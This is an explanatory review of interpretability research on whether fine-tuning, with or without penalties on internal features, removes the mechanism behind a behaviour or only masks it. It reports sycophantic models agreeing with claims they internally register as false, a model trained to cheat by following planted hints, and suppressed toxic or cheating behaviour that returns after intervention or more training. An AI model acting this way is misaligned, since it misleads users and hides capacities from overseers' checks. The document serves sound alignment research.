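# Penalising internal features during fine-tuning: does the mechanism change, or only the outputs?

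## What is an internal feature, and what would count as changing the mechanism behind a behaviour?

Fine-tuning means continuing to train a trained model on a smaller, more specialised set of examples, usually with much smaller adjustments than in the original training. Companies fine-tune language models to teach them a task, make them polite, or remove a habit such as agreeing with whatever the user claims. Most fine-tuning judges only the model's outputs. In a newer family of methods, researchers also locate a signal inside the model, such as one representing "the user wants agreement", and add a penalty that grows when this signal influences the answer. The habit often fades, but it is much harder to tell whether the model has stopped using the mechanism that produced it or still has that mechanism and no longer shows its effect in the outputs.

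### Activations, features and circuits

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to understand and edit such models, describes what happens in a layer. An attention block copies information from earlier tokens, a feed-forward block transforms each token's numbers separately, and both add their results to a running total called the residual stream. The numbers in that total, at a given layer and for a given input, are activations. They change with every input, whereas the weights, which the model learned in training, stay the same. Because layers add to the total instead of overwriting it, whatever an early layer writes tends to remain available to later ones.

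A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own state, that the activations represent: the text is in French, the subject is plural, the applicant is a woman. It would be convenient if each neuron (a single unit in a feed-forward block) stood for one feature. Most do not. Networks represent more features than they have neurons by giving the features nearly perpendicular directions in the space of activations, and a single neuron then responds to several unrelated things. So researchers mostly look for directions. The simplest recipe is the difference of means. Collect activations *z* on texts that contain the concept and on texts that do not, average each group, and subtract:

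*v* = mean(*z* with the concept) − mean(*z* without the concept)

Projecting a new activation onto *v* gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. Subtracting that projection from the activation removes the component along *v*, which is one form of ablation.

This recipe needs someone to name the concept first. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few active features out of a very large dictionary. In the notation of Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*,

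*x* = *b* + Σ *f*ᵢ(*x*) *v*ᵢ + *ε*(*x*)

where the *v*ᵢ are fixed directions, the *f*ᵢ(*x*) are their strengths on this input (nearly all zero), *b* is a constant and *ε* is whatever the SAE fails to reproduce. For Pythia-70M, a very small open language model, their dictionaries had 64 times as many entries as the activations had dimensions, and the error still amounted to between 1 and 15% of the variance. A person, or another model, then looks at the texts on which an entry is active and gives it a name. The name is an interpretation and can be wrong.

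To check whether activations carry a given property, researchers usually fit a probe, which *Beyond Decodability* (2026) defines narrowly as a classifier that predicts the property from an activation inside the model. They usually measure a probe by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen example with the property than to a randomly chosen example without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1.0 is perfect.

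The mechanism, or circuit, behind a behaviour is the set of internal components and connections through which the model produces it. Marks and colleagues found a circuit for subject-verb agreement. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the verb has to agree with "athlete" and not with the nearer "managers". For each feature, they estimated how much the model's preference between singular and plural verbs would change if the feature took the value it has when the subject is plural instead of singular, or the reverse. They kept the features with large effects. Some of these detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others detect where the relative clause begins and ends and carry the subject's number across it, and a last group promotes singular or plural verbs. The circuit had 86 nodes and recovered only about a fifth of the model's performance on the task, so even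 a circuit that makes sense can be a partial account.

Training changes circuits by way of the loss, a number that measures how bad the model's outputs are on the training examples. Each training step nudges the weights in the direction that lowers it. The loss has an obvious blind spot. If every waterbird in a set of photographs stands in front of water, a model that recognises water earns the same loss as one that recognises birds. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, fill the gap with a second term:

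loss = task loss + λ × penalty

The penalty grows with an unwanted feature's contribution, meaning how much the output depends on it, and λ sets the penalty's weight.

### Encoding a concept and using it

A model that reads résumés and scores applicants can encode gender without using it. It encodes gender if someone could recover the applicant's gender from the activations. It uses gender if the score would change when the gender changed and everything else stayed the same. Fel and colleagues, who also use this example, call the second property reliance. A fair model may encode gender as long as its score does not rely on it.

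In practice it is hard to stop a model from encoding gender. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) made 4,000 variants of 100 neutral résumés without names, changing only details such as languages, hobbies and volunteering. Language models still inferred ethnicity from the languages and gender from the hobbies and activities, and they favoured résumés with markers of Chinese and Caucasian men.

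Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, illustrate how a model can encode a feature without using it much. With short test prompts and an instruction not to discriminate, the four open models they examined treated Black and white applicants almost alike, with gaps under 2%. When they added a company's name, location and culture statement and kept the instruction, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2% to 11%, in favour of Black applicants. They had computed race and gender directions by difference of means on short synthetic scenarios, much like those in which the instruction had worked. Shifting every activation to the midpoint between the two groups along those directions reduced the gaps to below 2.5%. The most natural reading is that the models encoded race in both settings but used it mainly in the realistic one.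 In the cases the researchers checked, the models' written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

A probe can therefore show that a model encodes a property, but not that the model uses it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) examined the gap between what a representation contains and what a model relies on, and *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) states that a probe's ability to extract a property is necessary but not sufficient for the model to use it. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), for example, probes read the number of times a letter occurs in a word with more than 80% accuracy at most layers, even when the model failed to carry that count to its output and answered incorrectly.

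The opposite mistake is to treat a direction as the cause of a behaviour when it is not. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examines a small model at a stage of training when it chose the right answer less often than chance. At that stage, a linear direction neatly separated inputs with a repetition from inputs without one. If that direction had caused the errors, subtracting it should have raised accuracy. Instead, accuracy fell from 0.317 to 0.290 when the researchers subtracted it, and to 0.230 when they subtracted four times as much.

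### Four ways for a behaviour to disappear

Suppose developers find that their résumé-screening model favours one gender. They fine-tune it, and the difference disappears on their test résumés. At least four things may have happened inside the model.

1. Encoded but unused: the activations still represent gender, and the score no longer depends on it.
2. Erased: at the layer where the developers intervened, no probe they try can recover gender any more.
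3. Re-encoded: the model represents gender along another direction or in another form, and the score still depends on it by that route.
4. Overridden: the old computation runs as before, and something later in the model cancels or masks its result.

Researchers have found each of these cases in real networks, mostly small ones. Fel and colleagues trained an image classifier on pictures of birds in which the background always predicted the label. After ordinary training, its accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 51.6%. Several of their penalties raised that to at least 93%, while a probe fitted before the training still read the background almost perfectly, so the background was encoded but unused. Another penalty in the same experiments made the activations for land and water backgrounds collapse onto each other, so that even a newly fitted nonlinear probe failed. This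 is erasure, with two provisos. Attention can fetch information from other tokens, so a concept missing in one place may still reach the output from another. Also, the failure of every probe tried so far does not prove that the concept is absent.

Re-encoding can go unnoticed even when a score still depends on gender, because developers see outputs only on the inputs they test and may take a low penalty as proof of success. In a small network that Fel and colleagues built to study this, they repeatedly removed the direction of an unwanted feature at short intervals. A linear probe soon found almost no trace of the feature, but the network kept using it through a nonlinear code.

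The clearest example of an override comes from Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. Suppose a network that counts how often the letter *a* occurs in a string is fine-tuned to count *b*, on strings in which the *b*s always outnumber the *a*s by the same amount. The network can succeed by counting *a* as before and adding a constant. Jain and colleagues call such a thin addition a wrapper, and in their artificial tasks fine-tuning typically produced wrappers and left the underlying ability intact. An override can be even smaller. In the toy networks of *Hidden not Deleted* (2026), a suppressed feature could remain usable just below the threshold at which a unit starts to pass signals on, and restoring a single number, the unit's bias, partly exposed it. That study leaves open whether language models behave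 the same way.

Research on unlearning, which tries to make models forget particular data, has its own way of classifying change. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) distinguishes suppressed behaviour, weakened representations and complete removal. It has no category for a concept that is fully encoded but unused. That omission is reasonable for unlearning, because a model in that state has not forgotten the secret, but the same state can be enough for someone who wants a fair screener.

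### Which of these is a change of mechanism?

A screener's mechanism has changed if it still encodes gender but no longer uses it, because the path from gender to score is gone. The mechanism has also changed if the screener has erased gender, at least for the affected tokens and from the layer of the erasure onwards. It has not changed in an overridden screener, which keeps the old mechanism and adds to it.

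Whether re-encoding a feature changes the mechanism depends on what "mechanism" means. The components have changed, and on a strict reading so has the circuit, but the screener still computes a score from gender, which is what the developers wanted to stop. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2022) defines two models as mechanistically similar if they are insensitive to the same changes in the input. For example, swapping the background reduces the accuracy of an image classifier that relies on the background but not of one that relies on shape, so the two are not mechanistically similar. By this definition, a re-encoded screener has the same mechanism as the old one, since both respond to a change of gender.

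The definition doesn't handle overrides well, though. If the override worked on every possible input, the screener would be insensitive to gender, and Lubana and colleagues would have to class it with the screeners that really ignore gender. It differs from those screeners in how easily the old behaviour comes back when the override fails. Judging whether the mechanism changed therefore requires checking more than current outputs, including whether the old behaviour returns on new inputs, when someone intervenes on the activations, or after a little more training.

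Karvonen and Marks's longer prompts show a behaviour returning on new inputs. A behaviour can also return when researchers intervene on a model's internal features. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied image classifiers that had been made to forget a class by 12 unlearning methods. They pushed the internal features of that class back towards, and well past, their original values. With most methods the forgotten class came back, in several cases from 0% accuracy to 100%. This result needs careful interpretation because the push adds information from the original model. Even a classifier retrained without the class recovered it, which Jang and colleagues attribute to features left over from pretraining.

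Checking whether a behaviour returns after more training is the most practical of the three tests, since people keep fine-tuning models after release, but it is also the easiest to misread. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, trained the open model GPT-OSS-20B to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a planted hint. On questions it could otherwise answer, it then switched to the hinted wrong answer 70.3% of the time. Fine-tuning on honest answers cut this to 5.9%. Further training on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples raised the rate to 11.1%, while 2,000 examples of cheating raised it to 35.5%. The rise to 35.5% is weaker evidence than it seems that the original mechanism survived, because about 2,000 examples had been enough to create the cheating. The rise to 11.1% is more suggestive, because reasoning data teaches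 nothing about hints. But the model had followed hints 26.1% of the time before it was trained to cheat, so some of that rise may be a partial return to its original behaviour.

The return of a behaviour doesn't prove that the old mechanism was there all along. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026), researchers wrote a change of behaviour directly into a model's weights and then fine-tuned the model. Fine-tuning never undid more than 2% of the edit, even in runs where the behaviour largely reverted, so the old behaviour had come back some other way. A return is evidence of an intact mechanism only if the behaviour comes back faster than a model that never had it would learn it.

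## What does fine-tuning on outputs alone do to the mechanism?

Researchers usually find that fine-tuning on outputs alone leaves the mechanism behind an unwanted behaviour in place and changes how strongly, or on which inputs, it is active. In some cases the mechanism itself changes, sometimes quite thoroughly. Most of the studies look at toxic language or sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), and most use models small enough to analyse in detail. The question matters because there would be little reason to penalise internal features as well if ordinary fine-tuning already changed the mechanism.

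### Toxic language in GPT-2

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied GPT-2 medium, a small 2019 model that readily produces abuse when a prompt leans that way. They traced the abuse to the feed-forward blocks. Each neuron in such a block has a key vector *k*ᵢ, which determines how strongly an activation *x* switches the neuron on, and a value vector *v*ᵢ, which the neuron then adds to the residual stream. The block's output is the sum

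Σ *g*(*x* · *k*ᵢ) *v*ᵢ

where *g* lets large positive numbers through almost unchanged and turns negative ones into small negative numbers close to zero.

A value vector is fixed, so one can work out which words it makes more likely whenever its neuron is active. Lee and colleagues first trained a linear probe to tell toxic comments from harmless ones. They then selected the value vectors closest in direction to the probe and found that these promoted swear words and insults. To test whether such vectors affected the output, they subtracted one from the last layer as the model generated text. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke abuse, this lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305.

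Next they trained the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred (*y*⁺) and one rejected (*y*⁻). Its loss for each pair is

−log sigmoid( β [ log(π(*y*⁺)/π₀(*y*⁺)) − log(π(*y*⁻)/π₀(*y*⁻)) ] )

Here π is the probability that the model being trained gives an answer, π₀ is the probability from a frozen copy of the original model, and β is a constant. The loss falls as the model shifts probability from the rejected answer to the preferred one, relative to the frozen copy. The formula has no term for activations. After training on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations, the model's toxicity score was 0.208.

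Fine-tuning barely changed the toxic vectors. Every set of weights in the model, including these vectors, kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original. The activations reaching the toxic neurons had changed instead. Tiny adjustments to many value vectors in earlier layers added up to a consistent shift in the residual stream, which Lee and colleagues call an offset. This offset moved activations away from the region where the toxic keys respond. Most of the adjusted vectors had moved in the direction opposite to the offset, but their neurons were idle on these prompts. Idle neurons have slightly negative outputs, which reversed the direction of the adjustments' effect. Training could therefore spread the change over thousands of idle neurons and barely disturb the rest of the model's language.

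To undo the training, the researchers multiplied the key vectors of just seven toxic neurons by ten. Toxicity rose to 0.458, about its level before DPO, and the model predicted ordinary text as well as it had after DPO. So DPO had bypassed the toxic neurons. This closely resembles the wrappers that Jain and colleagues found in their artificial tasks, except that DPO's change comes before the old computation and reduces its input, instead of correcting its result afterwards. Lee and colleagues suspect that the frozen copy in the DPO loss explains the difference, because it discourages large changes, but they did not test this.

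The tenfold scaling doesn't change which activations switch a neuron on, since *x* · *k*ᵢ keeps its sign, but it makes the neuron respond at least ten times as strongly when it is on. The experiment therefore shows that the toxic vectors still produce toxicity when strongly activated, but not that the original computation remained intact.

It also leaves open how much of DPO's effect ran through those neurons. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2025), with Lee as a co-author, measured this in GPT-2 medium and three newer models in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* They used activation patching, which means copying activations from one run into another to see their effect. In each model as it was before DPO, they set the 256 most toxic neurons to their average activations after DPO. This produced 24% of DPO's drop in toxicity in GPT-2, 16.5% in Mistral 7B, and about 3% in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2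 2B, so quieting these neurons explains only part of the drop.

Yang and colleagues instead describe a very diffuse mechanism, in which DPO slightly changed the activations of neurons throughout the feed-forward blocks. Depending on the model, 52 to 58% of these neurons ended up adding less along the toxicity direction. The rest added more, which cancelled most of that reduction, and the fall in toxicity is the net effect. The neurons that reduced toxicity fall into four groups, according to whether their value vectors point towards or away from toxicity and whether their activations are normally positive or negative. Activations fell in neurons pointing towards toxicity and rose in those pointing away. The earlier account covered only the group that points towards toxicity and has positive activations.

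| Toxicity score | GPT-2 medium | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| After DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| No DPO, 256 most toxic neurons patched | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| No DPO, all four groups patched | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |
| No DPO, 1% edit to 55% of neurons | 0.203 | 0.241 | 0.216 | 0.125 |

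(The GPT-2 scores differ from those of Lee and colleagues because the two teams used different toxicity classifiers.)

Patching all four groups comes close to DPO or beats it, but this is less impressive given that the groups contain more than half of all feed-forward neurons and the researchers had selected them for having moved away from toxicity. The last row of the table is better evidence because it uses nothing from the DPO-trained model. For that row, the researchers changed the activations of 55% of the neurons by only 1% each, up or down depending on the direction of the neuron's value vector. This matched or beat DPO on toxicity in all four models, although the generated text overlapped somewhat less with real Wikipedia continuations.

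Both studies found that the weights barely changed and that the model kept its capacity for toxic language. They differ on which parts of the network suppress it, which matters to anyone who wants to undo the suppression or check for it. If the suppression depended on a handful of neurons, an inspector could monitor those. Yang and colleagues infer from how slight the change is that a small disturbance almost anywhere in the network might bring the toxic language back.

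### Sycophancy and the signal that the user is wrong

When a sycophantic model agrees with a false claim, it may or may not represent the claim as false internally. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) examines this in twelve open models from five companies, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The study looks at attention heads, the parallel units within an attention block that each copy their own selection of information between tokens. In one set of prompts, a user proposes a right or wrong answer to a trivia question and asks for confirmation. In the other, the model judges whether a statement is true, with no user opinion given. For each task, Pandey ranked the heads by how much their output differed between the true and false versions. Between 40 and 87% of the top heads for one task were also top heads for the other, whereas chance would give about one head in common.

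A shared ranking could be a coincidence, so Pandey ran several interventions. Activation patching copied the shared heads' outputs from a run with a correct claim into a run with a wrong one. This shifted the answer, while patching random heads did almost nothing. Projection ablation removed the sycophancy direction from the residual stream. This direction is the difference in mean activations between prompts where the user is wrong and prompts where the user is right. In Gemma 2 27B, removing it raised agreement with false claims from 10.5% to 100%. Path patching changes only what one component passes to another along a single connection. In Gemma 2 2B, the effects of 275 such connections on the two tasks correlated at 0.993, so the heads seem to be connected in the same way for both.

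When Pandey silenced the shared heads in Gemma 2 2B, agreement with false claims rose from 28% to 81%, while accuracy on plain true-or-false questions stayed at about 70%. In that model, the heads carry a "this is wrong" signal that reduces sycophancy. The shared heads have a different role in Qwen3 8B, where silencing them lowered agreement by 61 points.

To see what training does to the circuit, Pandey compared Llama 3.1 70B with Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta built from the same base weights, changing only the later training. Agreement with false claims fell from 39% in Llama 3.1 to 3.5% in Llama 3.3. The two tasks shared 57 of their top 72 heads in Llama 3.1 and 51 in Llama 3.3. Removing the sycophancy direction raised agreement by 10.5 percentage points in Llama 3.1 and by 27 points in Llama 3.3. Pandey concludes that the new training masked the circuit without removing it and left it easier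 to reach by intervention.

The error signal, which a developer would want to keep, survived the training. Removing the signal's direction had a larger effect in Llama 3.3 than in Llama 3.1, which suggests that Llama 3.3's better behaviour depends more on that signal. The training may therefore have changed how the model uses what it detects. Even with the direction removed, Llama 3.3 agreed only about 30% of the time, less than the untouched Llama 3.1, so some of the improvement must come from something other than this signal. The study does not trace the mechanism that produces agreement. Silencing the shared heads had no clear effect in either 70B model, which Pandey attributes to redundancy, since other parts of a large network can take over when a few heads drop out.

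A smaller experiment avoids the problem that Meta changed many things at once. Pandey trained Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 2B with DPO against sycophancy, and trained a second copy of each on the same prompts with shuffled preferences. The real training cut sycophancy from 28% to 2% in Mistral and from 52% to 28% in Gemma. A probe trained to detect when the user is wrong, then tested on plain false statements, scored almost the same before and after this training (AUROC 0.844 and 0.836 in Mistral, 0.674 and 0.648 in Gemma). The shuffled training did not change the score either. So sycophancy can nearly vanish while a probe can still read the error signal, though the model may not use that signal.

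A closely related habit, switching to an answer because a hint suggests it, can be traced in more detail because some developers publish checkpoints from each stage of training. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, gave models multiple-choice questions with a worthless hint, such as a user's remark that the answer is probably B. They measured how often a model switched from a correct answer to the hinted one. In three models, replacing the outputs of eight attention heads with their outputs from a run without the hint reversed 69 to 92% of the switches, pooled over four kinds of hint. Doing the same to random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%.

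These heads were there before any assistant training. Gupta and colleagues copied the base model's query and output weights for the heads (the weights that determine what a head looks for and what it writes) into the finished assistant, and it followed hints about as often as before. They also fine-tuned a base model on about 200 ordinary assistant conversations with no hints in them. It picked up the habit along with the chat format, following hints in that format at least as often as a model fine-tuned on 939,000 examples.

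The last training stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, increased the influence of hints in 12 of 13 comparisons. To find out how, the researchers took the checkpoints from before and after this stage and swapped their attention patterns (which tokens each head looks at) in six middle layers. The swap moved each checkpoint's behaviour 61 to 73% of the way to the other's. A first round of controls failed a rule the researchers set in advance, because the random layers included one that holds an important head of the circuit. A second round without that layer moved the behaviour by less than 30%. The evidence is decent for two model families at 7 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers claim only that later training did not build the circuit, since it may still have altered other parts of the model.

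### Corrupting a circuit and getting it back

In these cases training left the key components mostly alone, but Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) showed in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* that it can also change them outright. They studied GPT-2 small on a task whose circuit other researchers had already mapped. Given "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Mark gave flowers to", the model should continue with "Rebecca". Heads called name movers copy the right name to the output, while negative name movers make that name less likely. A further group steers the name movers away from the repeated name.

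Fine-tuning on correct sentences strengthened this circuit and recruited extra heads that did the same jobs. Fine-tuning on sentences that end in the repeated name ("Mark gave flowers to Mark") reversed its effect. The model's score for the right name minus its score for the repeated one fell from 3.55 to −11.06 after five passes through the data. The mechanism changed too, even though the model was trained only on outputs. A main name mover now promoted "Mark" and suppressed "Rebecca", and the negative name movers now suppressed "Mark".

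With a different corruption, which used random names as the endings, the model still ranked the right name first after three passes, but only narrowly (a score of 21.70, against 21.40 for an unrelated name). The name movers could no longer copy the right name, and checking only the model's first choice would have missed this.

When Chhabra and colleagues then retrained the corrupted models on correct sentences, performance recovered, and the same heads resumed their old functions, more strongly than in the original model. The same happened in a second task, comparing numbers. The old mechanism need not have survived the corruption for this to happen, because the retraining data taught exactly the task in question, and GPT-2's other layers, which had developed around the original circuit, made that circuit the easiest solution to find again.

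Further training doesn't always bring old behaviour back. He and colleagues saw cheating partly return after training on unrelated reasoning examples, but *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found no such effect from harmless additional training. Its models had been pretrained on different mixtures of text and so started with different tendencies to misbehave. During the extra fine-tuning, they generally stayed as misaligned as they had been at the end of post-training.

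### When ordinary training changes more

The clearest recent examples of fine-tuning adding new mechanisms come from training models to reason. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) reports that supervised fine-tuning and distillation (training on another model's outputs) steadily added attention heads to the circuit that solves the problems, and these heads stayed. With GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores each answer against others to the same prompt, heads joined the circuit and dropped out again during training. All of these heads existed before training, so they were new only to the circuit. The results come from Qwen models and a single Llama model, and the method finds circuits for particular prompts, so other prompts might give other heads. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (2025) reports a milder effect on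 mathematical problems, with activity inside the network becoming stronger and more varied.

Preference training can also change features that it doesn't explicitly target. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) applied six preference-training methods to three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, then tested how easily a linear probe could separate preferred from rejected answers. Two methods made this easier and two left it about the same. DPO and ORPO made it harder in Llama 3.2 and Qwen3, DPO mainly by rotating features that the original and trained models share, and ORPO by weakening them. Some of this is damage to the model, as ORPO cut Llama's score on a general benchmark from 6.33 to 2.12. Sinha and colleagues did not intervene on any component, so they can't say whether the rotated features affect behaviour. But if ordinary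 DPO can rotate a feature, a concept direction computed before training may be wrong afterwards, and a probe may fail on the trained model even though the concept is still there.

The amount of internal change is also a poor guide to whether a mechanism has changed. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, found that the layers that changed most during fine-tuning were largely not the ones containing the components that drive task performance. Copying activations between models is more informative because it tests what the change does. Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment is Localized*, copied activations between a base and a preference-trained Llama 3.2 1B and found the effect of the training in the middle layers, roughly where Gupta and colleagues found theirs.

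It is unclear how far these findings carry over to the models people use. Most of the detailed tracing stops at models of 8 to 14 billion parameters and concerns toxicity, multiple-choice answers or single-turn trivia. Above that size, the main evidence comes from Pandey's pair of Llama models. All of these models are open, since the methods need access to the internals, and none is nearly as capable as the strongest current systems.

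Most of the results would fit the explanation that fine-tuning changes a model's parts only when using them a little more or less is not enough to fit the training data. GPT-2 could avoid swearing by bypassing a few thousand weights, whereas ending the sentence with "Mark" required the name movers to do the opposite of what they normally do. None of these experiments deliberately varied whether the existing parts were enough, so this remains a guess. If it is right, output-only training is poorly suited to removing habits like sycophancy, because a model that already detects the user's error can learn to give the right answer without losing the mechanism that produces the wrong one.

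Comparing a feature penalty with the model before fine-tuning is too easy a test, because ordinary fine-tuning can already cut sycophancy by more than 90%. A fair comparison uses a copy of the same model, fine-tuned on outputs until it shows the unwanted behaviour as rarely as the penalised model does, and then put through the same internal tests.

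## How is a feature's contribution turned into a loss term?

Fel and colleagues, who call their method reliance shaping, square the unwanted feature's contribution on each training example and add the average, weighted by λ, to the task loss:

loss = task loss + λ × mean(*c*²)

Here *c* is the contribution on one example. Squaring *c* penalises positive and negative contributions equally, so a résumé screener that adds two points for women gets the same penalty as one that adds two points for men. To compute *c*, someone has to decide what the feature is, where in the model to measure it, and what it means for the output to depend on the feature.

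### From pixels to concepts

The idea comes from image recognition. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, altered a standard set of handwritten digits so that a small grey square in one corner gave the answer away. In the training images the square's shade depended on the digit, and in the test images it was random. A small network scored 99.6% in training and 55% on the test. Ross and colleagues then marked the squares as irrelevant and added this term to the loss:

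λ × Σ [ *A*(*n*, *d*) × ∂*L*(*n*) / ∂*x*(*n*, *d*) ]²

The sum runs over images *n* and pixels *d*. *x*(*n*, *d*) is the brightness of a pixel, *A*(*n*, *d*) is 1 for marked pixels and 0 for the rest, and *L*(*n*) is the sum of the log-probabilities that the network gives to the ten digits. The derivative, or gradient, is the rate at which *L* changes as the pixel gets brighter. With this term the network scored about 96% on the test, the same as when it was trained on unaltered digits. Drucker and Le Cun had already penalised input gradients in 1992, but they did so for every pixel, to improve accuracy in general.

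Ross and colleagues pushed down the gradients of irrelevant pixels but did not push up those of relevant pixels, because nobody knows in advance how large those should be. *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (2026), which adapts the approach to vision transformers (image models built from attention blocks), does both. It also adds a term that keeps the predictions close to the original model's, because accuracy dropped severely without it.

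Marking pixels works only if the unwanted feature has a specific location in the image. In *From Hope to Safety*, Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023) brightened hand X-rays from a single age group, so that a network trained to estimate age learned to rely on brightness. Since the whole image is brighter, there is no particular region to mark, and the pixel penalty left accuracy on brightened test images at 49.8%. Dreyer and colleagues instead chose a layer inside the network, found the direction in its activations that corresponds to brightness, and penalised the squared gradient of the output along that direction. Accuracy on brightened images rose to 77.7%, close to the 78.8% on normal ones. Training was also faster than with the pixel penalty, because the extra gradient has to travel only part of the way back through the network. In the network they timed, training took about 20% longer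 than usual, compared with 73% longer for the pixel penalty.

This version matters even more for language models, because a feature such as "the user wants agreement" is not located at any particular word. Fel and colleagues applied the method to language models of up to 32 billion parameters and compared several ways of measuring a feature's contribution.

### Examples, a layer and a direction

Developers first collect examples with and without the concept, and the two sets should otherwise be as similar as possible. For their bird classifier, Fel and colleagues pasted each of 64 birds onto a land background and a water background, which gave 128 images and required no labels for the birds. If the water images had shown mostly waterbirds, the difference of means would have captured the type of bird as well as the background, and the penalty would have penalised the classifier for recognising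 birds.

For sycophancy, OLMo 3 7B, an open language model, answered factual multiple-choice questions and was then told that its correct answers were wrong. It abandoned the correct answer in 2,217 conversations and kept it in 2,489.

Sometimes nobody has labelled the concept. In one experiment by Fel and colleagues, a classifier had to detect collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, but every patient with a collapsed lung in the training data also had a chest drain, the usual treatment. The researchers trained an SAE on the activations and kept the 120 features that best separated the two groups. They then asked a language model to look at the images that activated each feature and rate how likely the feature was to be a shortcut. They used the top-rated features to score a pool of 600 X-rays, and took the highest- and lowest-scoring images as examples with and without the shortcut. The procedure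 was not entirely label-free, because they had balanced that pool using drain labels.

The chosen layer divides the model into an encoder, which produces the activation *z*, and a readout, which turns *z* into a score *s*(*z*) that must be a single number. For a classifier, the score can be a logit, which is a class's raw score before conversion to probabilities. For DPO, Fel and colleagues used the preference margin, which measures how strongly the model favours the preferred answer over the rejected one. They measured the activations after block 17 of OLMo's 32, and averaged over the top 10% of tokens in each answer.

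There is no rule for choosing the layer, and Dreyer and colleagues call it an open question. Abstract concepts tend to appear only in later layers, but a penalty at a late layer doesn't cover uses of the concept that earlier layers have already combined into other features.

The last ingredient is the concept direction *v*, usually the difference of means scaled to length 1. Any activation can then be written as

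*z* = *z*₀ + *b* *v*

where *b* = *z* · *v* is the concept's coordinate and *z*₀ is everything else in the activation.

### Measuring the contribution

Suppose a résumé screener has a linear readout, *s* = 2*a* + 0.5*b*, where *a* stands for experience and *b* for gender (positive for women, negative for men). Anna has *a* = 3 and *b* = 2, so she scores 7. Ben has the same experience but *b* = −2, so he scores 5. The table gives the gender feature's contribution to Anna's score under six measures, and the resulting penalty averaged over both applicants. The last column applies the same measures to a different readout, *s* = min(1, *b*), which stops rising once *b* reaches 1.

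| Measure | Definition of *c* | Anna, linear readout | Mean of *c*², Anna and Ben | *s* = min(1, *b*) at *b* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | slope of *s* along *v* at *z* | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Gradient × input | *b* × slope at *z* | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | *b* × average slope between coordinate 0 and *b* | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Deletion | *s*(*z*) − *s*(*z*₀) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Noise | *s*(*z* + *ξv*) − *s*(*z*), with *ξ* random, mean 0, variance 1 | 0.5*ξ* | 0.25 | 0 unless *ξ* < −1 |
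| Swap | *s*(*z*₀ + *b*′*v*) − *s*(*z*), with *b*′ from another example | −2 (Ben's *b*′) | 2 | −3 (Ben's *b*′) |

(For the swap penalty, each applicant receives a coordinate drawn at random from the two, so half of the swaps change nothing.)

For the linear readout, every penalty in the table is a constant times the squared weight on gender, 0.5² = 0.25. The constant is 1 for the gradient, the average of *b*² (here 4) for gradient × input, integrated gradients and deletion, the variance of the noise for noise, and twice the variance of *b* (here 8) for swapping. The penalties therefore differ only in scale, which changing λ can offset. The gradient with λ = 0.8 has the same effect as deletion with λ = 0.2 or swapping with λ = 0.1. Fel and colleagues proved a more general result for linear readouts on fixed activations. If some readout reaches the lowest possible task loss without using the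 concept, then minimising the task loss plus any of these penalties, at any positive λ, gives exactly such readouts.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients, a method that adds up the gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline to the actual input. The contributions sum to the difference in output between the baseline and the input. Here only one coordinate changes along the line, so its contribution is the whole difference, which equals the deletion effect. For a single direction, deletion therefore gives the same number with less computation.

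Both measures treat *b* = 0 as "no gender information", which is reasonable only if the activations are centred. Otherwise, 0 may be a value that no real input produces. Swapping avoids this problem because it uses the coordinate of a real example.

### When the gradient misses the contribution

The measures stop agreeing when the readout is not linear. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with the readout in the last column of the table, which they write in the equivalent form 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*). At *b* = 2 the curve is flat, so the gradient and gradient × input are both 0. Yet removing the feature lowers the output from 1 to 0. A penalty based on the gradient would add nothing to the loss for this example and would not cause training to change anything.

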